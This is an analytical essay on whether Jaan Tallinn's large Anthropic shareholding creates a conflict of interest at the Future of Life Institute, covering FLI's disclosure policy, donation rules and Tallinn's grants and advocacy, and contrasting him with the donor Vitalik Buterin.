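The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) covers directors, officers, committee members and staff. It defines a potential conflict broadly, as a personal, professional or financial interest that might influence someone's judgement, or that merely appears to. An actual conflict is one so substantial that nobody could reasonably expect the person to judge independently. For the board, the procedure is as follows:

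1. A director who becomes aware of a potential conflict tells the board and gives it all the relevant facts. If the director keeps quiet, any colleague who knows about it should speak up.
2. The director may give a view on whether there is a conflict, then leaves while the others discuss the question and vote on it.
3. If they find a conflict, the director may offer useful information about the transaction, then leaves again and does not vote.
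4. The remaining directors consider whether the transaction is in FLI's interest, whether it is fair, and whether FLI could reasonably get a better one.

These steps suit a salary, a purchase or a grant. In 2024, for example, FLI gave $21,000 through SFF to CAIS, where Tallinn had been a board member the year before. If he was still on that board, he had duties to both organizations and should have told FLI's other directors. SFF's list does not show whether he told them.

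The conflict-of-interest procedure is poorly suited to decisions about policy positions. Suppose FLI's board is deciding whether to back a law that would stop Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, from training its next one. Tallinn would have to disclose a potential conflict because he owns part of Anthropic, but he might not have to sit out the vote. Conflicted directors must sit out only votes on a "transaction", and a campaign is not obviously one. He would still be bound by a general rule, covering every decision, against using a position at FLI to further "outside interests or personal agenda".

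The acknowledgement that directors sign each year has a similar gap. They must list only entities that they own "as a sole proprietor or a partner" and that have a relationship with FLI. A director who is an ordinary shareholder in a company that gives FLI no money could reasonably leave that company out.

### The stake in Anthropic

Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei asked Tallinn for money in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn then led the company's first major funding round, which raised $124 million. *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) puts his stake in Anthropic at about $18 billion.

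An $18 billion stake would be about 1.4% of Anthropic at its $1.27 trillion valuation at the close of its first day on the stock market, November 19, 2026 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). The same day, Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026) estimated his total assets at €15.5 billion. The stake and asset figures are both press estimates, but together they suggest that Anthropic shares now make up most of his fortune. If the $18 billion is right, a 1% change in the share price changes his wealth by $180 million, nearly four times what FLI spent in 2025.

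Tallinn says he invests in AI companies because somebody was going to fund them anyway. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, 2023). This strategy works only if his money replaces someone else's and a concerned investor can change what the company does. By 2023 he thought it had failed.

Tallinn has since described his influence at Anthropic as slight. In an April 2026 podcast episode, *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, the physicist Steve Hsu asked whether he had helped persuade the company to delay the release of its Mythos model. Tallinn said he had not done so directly. He said that Anthropic's board had grown, that individual stakeholders had less and less say, and that things moved too fast to follow from out of town. He also said that he couldn't make a company do something it didn't want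 to do.

In the same interview he said he had deliberately turned down a seat on Anthropic's board. He saw it as a conflict of interest that would interfere with his work with FLI. (The transcript assigns this answer to an interviewer, but the speaker says he led Anthropic's first round, so it must be Tallinn.)

By refusing the seat on Anthropic's board, Tallinn avoided the conflict that a director's legal duty to the company would have created. He still had a financial interest in Anthropic. That interest has since grown far larger, and FLI's policy treats it as a potential conflict in itself.

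### Does the ban on AI company money cover Tallinn?

FLI refuses donations from large technology companies and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. The current version of the rule names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, while the older version named no companies.

As worded, the rule covers companies but not their shareholders, so Tallinn could sell Anthropic shares and give FLI the proceeds, or perhaps give it the shares themselves. FLI might still refuse such a gift if it decided that accepting would defeat the purpose of the rule, which is presumably to keep AI companies from buying influence over its work. The same uncertainty applies to Musk, whose early support FLI acknowledges on the page where it says it doesn't take his company's money.

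None of the six grants on SFF's list raises this problem, because the last came from a 2020 round and Tallinn invested in 2021. The gap matters for any later gift, and would matter more if FLI ran short of money.

FLI could easily be more open about Tallinn's stake in Anthropic. On its current *Finances* page, it says that it refuses money from Anthropic and, a few lines later, lists Tallinn as a director and past donor, but it does not mention the stake there.

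### Who benefits from the advocacy?

Critics of FLI can point out that a few rich people, whom nobody elected, pay for much of the advocacy on AI policy. FLI's own money comes mainly from one programmer's cryptocurrency. Tallinn helps to pay for CAIS and its advocacy arm, a British think tank, and PauseAI Global. He and Dustin Moskovitz, his fellow funder at SFF, are two of the field's main donors, and both invested early in Anthropic, a company that their grantees want governments to regulate. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz also served as a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board.

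Regulation could also help that company. A trillion-dollar business can afford licences and outside audits more easily than a start-up can. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile from a conservative watchdog, reports critics' claim that FLI's proposed limits on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would lock in the technology giants' advantages. A director's shares can be a problem even if he sincerely prefers the rules that suit them, because outsiders cannot tell whether the shares influenced him.

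Tallinn co-founded FLI seven years before he invested in Anthropic, so he can't have set it up to protect the investment. The timing doesn't show how the stake affects his judgement now.

Tallinn's gifts are small compared with FLI's current budget. The six grants also come to only about 5% of the $13.5 million in contributions that FLI reported for 2014 to 2020, a total reached by summing the tax figures that InfluenceWatch reproduces. But in 2020 FLI spent only $468,809, and the grants listed in Tallinn's name that year were equal to 80% of that.

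The 2020 grants, with the money from the DAF and McCaleb, add up to $510,000, but FLI reported only $481,825 in contributions that year. FLI therefore can't have booked all the grants in 2020, and some probably arrived in 2021. Even so, Tallinn may well have been FLI's most important donor just before Buterin's gift.

One individual gave FLI $600,000 in 2023, nearly all of its income that year. InfluenceWatch does not name the donor. There is no particular evidence that it was Tallinn, but if it was, the gift would roughly double his known total.

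Tallinn has one of the board's five votes, so he can't outvote Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Krakovna. But his $1 million for Tegmark's MIT group makes it harder to treat all five votes as fully independent, though Tegmark would probably have agreed with him about AI without the money.

Tallinn also seems to do more than vote. In the interview with Hsu, he said "we" when describing FLI's open letters, and he knew of an internal debate about the 2023 call for a six-month pause. FLI included the deadline partly to show everyone, once it passed, that no pause was feasible without government intervention. Tallinn said his own strategy had for a while been to reach legislators directly or through FLI's work. He is now shifting to building public demand for rules, because lobbying has achieved little under the current US administration. This doesn't prove that he directs FLI, but he clearly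 regards it as one way to pursue his aims.

**FLI campaigns for limits that could cost him money.** This is the best of the three replies, but its strength depends on the limit. The 2023 letter called for a pause on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time, so a pause might have helped it catch up. FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence is a greater threat to his shares, because a leading lab has more to lose from it than almost anyone. It calls for broad support from scientists and the public before anyone develops AI that people would probably lose control of.

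Tallinn went further in an interview with the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg in early December 2026. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called for a halt to AI training and said he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people fail to keep AI under control. He argued that AI is helping to build more capable AI and "that process needs to stop". He also approved of the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. A shareholder who cared mainly about the share price would be unlikely to welcome that decision.

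Tallinn would let companies keep using the models they already have. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) gives his reason, that people could then prepare to take the next steps more carefully. This would preserve Anthropic's lead and spare it the cost of training new models, but a lasting halt would probably still cost Tallinn billions, because investors who value a company at more than $1 trillion are surely paying for models that don't exist yet. The suspicion that he is protecting a market leader makes more sense for milder rules, which raise costs for everyone and let the leaders carry on.

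FLI names Anthropic among the companies whose money it refuses, so Tallinn's stake in Anthropic has not exempted the company from that policy. This is weak evidence of anything more, because Anthropic loses nothing by the refusal. The decision also came as relations between Anthropic and its old allies were worsening. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. A better test would be whether Tallinn recuses himself when FLI considers a measure aimed at Anthropic and, if he doesn't, how he votes.

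### A larger donor with no seat

Vitalik Buterin gave FLI far more than Tallinn did and, according to FLI, has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Buterin says the same. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reproduces the opening lines of his March 13, 2026 post on X, where he says that people often connect him to FLI's policy actions because of his gift and that he wants to set the record straight.

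Buterin had expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for the Shiba Inu coins he donated, but it raised about $500 million, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*. Ergin reports in *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI’s Shift In Strategy* that the plans FLI first showed Buterin covered biosecurity, nuclear risk, AI and peace. FLI later put more of its effort into cultural and political campaigns. It justified this, as Buterin relayed in *Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying*, by saying that AGI was approaching fast and somebody had to counter the technology companies' lobbying.

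Vitalik Buterin feared that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" could provoke a backlash and produce solutions that are authoritarian and easy to break. One of his examples was the effort to make AI models and DNA synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests. He argued that people will find ways around such safeguards and that governments may then ban open-source AI. Or, as CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* summarises his argument, they may back one "approved" company to take over AI development. He would rather fund open-source defences such as air filtration, secure hardware and early detection of pandemics, and he had recently committed about $40 million to such work. He still praised FLI's "pro-human" declaration on AI for winning support across ideological and religious lines.

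Buterin's fear of a single approved company is similar to the critics' worry about Tallinn, but Buterin objected to FLI's methods and did not accuse anyone of profiting from them.

Ergin also reports that Buterin had raised his concerns with FLI directly several times. FLI has continued its political work. Buterin, though its largest donor, could not steer it from outside, because he had given the money without conditions and had nothing left to withhold. Tallinn has a vote and is rich enough to give again, although FLI can manage without his money for as long as Buterin's lasts.
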